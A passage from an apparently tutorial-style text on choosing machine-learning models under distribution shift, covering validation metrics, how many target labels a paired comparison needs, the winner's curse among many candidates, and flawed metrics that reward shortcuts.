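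The two measures also disagree in real experiments. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) tested 15 validation criteria on networks adapted to new data without target labels, using six adaptation methods and 21 pairs of training and target data. V-measure and FMI are measures of clustering, and BNM favours predictions that are both confident and varied.

| Criterion | Rank correlation with target accuracy | Average target accuracy of the chosen models |
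|---|---|---|
| V-measure | 0.65 | 66.3% |
| FMI | 0.58 | 60.8% |
| Accuracy on the original distribution | 0.50 | 65.6% |
| BNM | 0.35 | 64.3% |
| Best possible choice | | 69.9% |

FMI has a much higher correlation than BNM, but the models selected with it were worse on average. They were better than those selected with BNM for five of the six adaptation methods, but for the sixth they averaged 31.2%, compared with 63.8% for BNM. One failure of that size barely affects a correlation across thousands of checkpoints, so a developer who tests a metric on several shifts should look at the worst regret as well as the average.

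It is also a mistake to choose the model that loses the least accuracy under the shift. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested how well various measures pick the network with the smallest drop from training accuracy to accuracy on corrupted images. They warn that this network may have low accuracy on both. A model that scored 70% on ID data and 68% on shifted data would lose only two points, compared with 13 for model A, but it would be worse than all five models in the example.

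Nakai and colleagues also compared networks that differed in only one training setting, because large differences between architectures can dominate a correlation across all runs. A team that will only choose between learning rates should check that its metric tracks out-of-distribution performance when only the learning rate changes.

### How many target labels a comparison needs

Two models should be tested on the same cases, because this takes fewer labels than testing each on its own sample. When both models are right or both are wrong, the case doesn't help to show which is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. Let ψ be the share of cases that exactly one of the models gets right, and let δ be the difference in accuracy. Give each case a score of +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The average score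 is δ and its variance per case is ψ − δ². The number of labels needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus w is then

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,(\psi-\delta^2)}{w^2}.$$

Suppose that on 6% of target cases only model A is right, and on 4% only model B is right. The models then differ in correctness on 10% of cases, and A is two points more accurate. About 960 labels give an interval of plus or minus two points around the difference in accuracy. A typical interval would then run from about zero to four points, and half the time it would include zero and so fail to show which model is better.

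Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of labels is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\psi-\delta^2)}{\delta^2},$$

or about 1,950 in this example. A slightly more exact formula, which *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) uses to compare a new model with the one in service, gives 1,960. The next table applies the simpler formula to other cases.

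| Models differ in correctness on | Accuracy differs by 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of cases | 3,900 | 970 | 240 |
| 10% of cases | 7,800 | 1,950 | 480 |
| 20% of cases | 15,700 | 3,900 | 970 |

Small test sets can make different models look equivalent. In a simulated example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a test set of 500 cases had about 25% power and one of 2,000 had nearly 80%. With 200 labels and two models that differ in correctness on 10% of cases, the accuracy gap must be about six points for a test to have 80% power to detect it, so finding "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the models perform equally well.

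Testing the two models on separate samples would take about 6,000 labels per model. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) made the same comparison for 40 pairs of language models and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many cases as the paired test, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. The reduction from pairing is largest when the models tend to make the same mistakes.

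#### Ways to need fewer labels

When two models predict different labels in a two-class task, exactly one is right. A developer can therefore measure ψ on unlabelled target data, then label only the cases on which the models disagree. Of 1,950 randomly chosen patches, a pathologist would have to examine only about 195 to show which model is more accurate. Labelling only these cases doesn't measure either model's accuracy, and it doesn't work for log loss, which can differ even when the predicted labels are the same.

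For all other purposes, random sampling is a good way to choose cases for labelling. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compared it with more elaborate methods and found that it estimated performance very well under several kinds of shift. Picking cases that look difficult helps find faults, but it would make an ordinary accuracy estimate too low.

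Choosing a model also takes fewer labels than proving it is better. In the example with A and B, a developer who takes the model with the higher score will pick A about 80% of the time with 180 labels, and 95% of the time with 670. Choosing B instead loses two points of accuracy. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* accepts a one-sided error rate of about 16% when deciding whether to keep a new model, and notes that the conventional 5% would roughly double the number of labels. A stricter standard makes sense when switching models is expensive or when a worse model could harm patients.

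#### Log loss and related cases

The same approach works for log loss. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between two models' losses on the same case, detecting an average difference of δ with 80% power takes about 7.84s²/δ² labels. After recalibration, A and B differ by 0.03, so if s = 0.3, detecting that difference would take about 780 labels. A hundred labels can provide a first estimate of s, though the estimate may be too low if the sample contains none of the rare confident errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) extends the calculation to language models that answer each question several times.

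These formulas assume independent cases, but patches from one slide share a stain and a patient. Suppose the 1,950 patches come from ten slides, and the score differences of patches from the same slide have a correlation of just 0.05. The sample then gives about as much information as 180 independent patches. Adding slides would reduce the uncertainty much more than adding patches per slide. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, accounts for such correlation by resampling whole groups of related cases when it calculates the uncertainty.

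### Choosing among many candidates

The previous section's example of 20 equally good models showed that the highest score is partly luck, and the luck grows with the number of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the winner's score overstates its true performance on average:

$$(1-h)\,s\,\kappa_K.$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and h is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from real differences. κ_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal values, which is 1.16 for 5 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

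For example, suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of two, as they would with 400 labels and accuracy near 80%. Then h is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and s is 2.24 points.

| Candidates | Winner's measured lead over the average | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 points | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
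| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The winner's true lead grows with the number of candidates, so a wider search still finds better models if the metric measures the right thing. However, the winning score becomes less reliable as the search widens. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats choosing a winner and estimating its value as separate tasks. A developer can use all the selection data to choose the winner but needs a correction or new data to estimate its value.

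Shared test cases usually make the overstatement smaller in practice. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured it on 58 classification datasets by comparing the candidates' highest test score with the test score of the candidate chosen on validation data. The difference averaged 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 points with 80. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the candidate chosen on validation data was already better than average.

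#### When the metric itself has a flaw

A flawed metric is more dangerous than a noisy one because collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't reduce its error. Suppose the two-point scatter in the example came from a shortcut that raises some models' ID accuracy but is useless on the target. The table would be the same, but those models' scores would still be inflated on a fresh ID test set.

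*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a model that predicts the results of different treatments fits past data almost perfectly, but the treatment it recommends has no benefit. Testing the model on a held-out part of that data doesn't reveal the problem, because the error is concentrated in the few cases that resemble the recommended treatment.

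Searching over more candidates also makes it more likely that at least one will exploit the flaw. If 2% of candidates do so and get the top score, a pool of 5 has about a 10% chance of including one, and a pool of 100 has about an 87% chance.

In one of their protein tasks, Nagarsekar and colleagues tried choosing networks by a measure of internal activity, on the theory that lower values would go with better performance on new data. This typically selected a collapsed network, in which 99.8% of the units were inactive and the predictions were almost constant. In all 20 repetitions, the networks selected this way had lower squared error on the deployment data than the networks chosen by validation loss. But a network that predicts nearly the same value for every protein variant can't help a biologist find the best one. The failure showed up in the rank correlation between predictions and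 outcomes.

Several precautions reduce these risks:

- Keep the pool small, and exclude weak candidates by rules fixed in advance.
- Check the winner with a second metric that has different weaknesses. A developer who selects by recalibrated log loss might also look at worst-class accuracy and at how much the predictions vary.
- Correct for the number of comparisons when claiming that one model is better. Five models make ten pairs. Under Holm's method, which *evalci* applies, the strongest result has to reach the 0.5% level instead of 5%, which raises the 1,950 labels in the example to about 3,300.
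- Measure the chosen model once on a fresh target set. About 630 labels give an interval of plus or minus three points for a model with 82% accuracy.

If the chosen model fails the final test, the developer can choose another, but the test set is no longer fresh. The same problem grows when a team repeatedly replaces its current model with whichever new version scores higher. Suppose a change lowers true accuracy by one point and the comparison has a standard error of one point. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured change will be about 1.5 points too favourable on average.

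### Choosing for a particular situation

When developers suspect a shortcut and the model has to work for every group, worst-class accuracy is a safer validation metric than overall accuracy. Having group labels on the validation data would be better still, though in experiments by Yang and colleagues, not having them lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average.

Choosing a metric is hardest without target labels. Developers can reweight in-distribution data or estimate accuracy without labels, but both approaches depend on assumptions about the shift.

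Keeping the original, unadapted model in the pool is a sensible precaution, but it only helps if the metric ranks that model first when it is the best. Ericsson and colleagues included such a model, with an average target accuracy of 56.5%, when they tested adaptation without access to the original training data. For one adaptation method, selecting models by FMI still gave an average accuracy of only 1.6%.

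| Situation | Metric | Data | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use only the labels, and all errors are equally bad | Accuracy | Labelled shifted data if available, otherwise ID data | Models that tie on ID data may differ widely on the target |
| People need the probabilities | Log loss or Brier score after recalibration | Labelled target data, with separate parts for fitting and scoring | The fitted confidence may not suit later data |
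| Errors have unequal costs | Average decision loss at the threshold in use, or a proper score weighted towards the plausible thresholds | Labelled data with the target's share of each class | The costs or class shares may be wrong or may change |
| Developers suspect a shortcut | Worst-group accuracy, or worst-class accuracy if there are no group labels | Labelled data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label | Other shortcuts may remain hidden, and false alarms may increase |
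| There are no target labels | ID accuracy, with agreement between models as a warning sign | Labelled ID data and unlabelled target data | The link between inputs and labels may change unnoticed, and all the models may share the same error |
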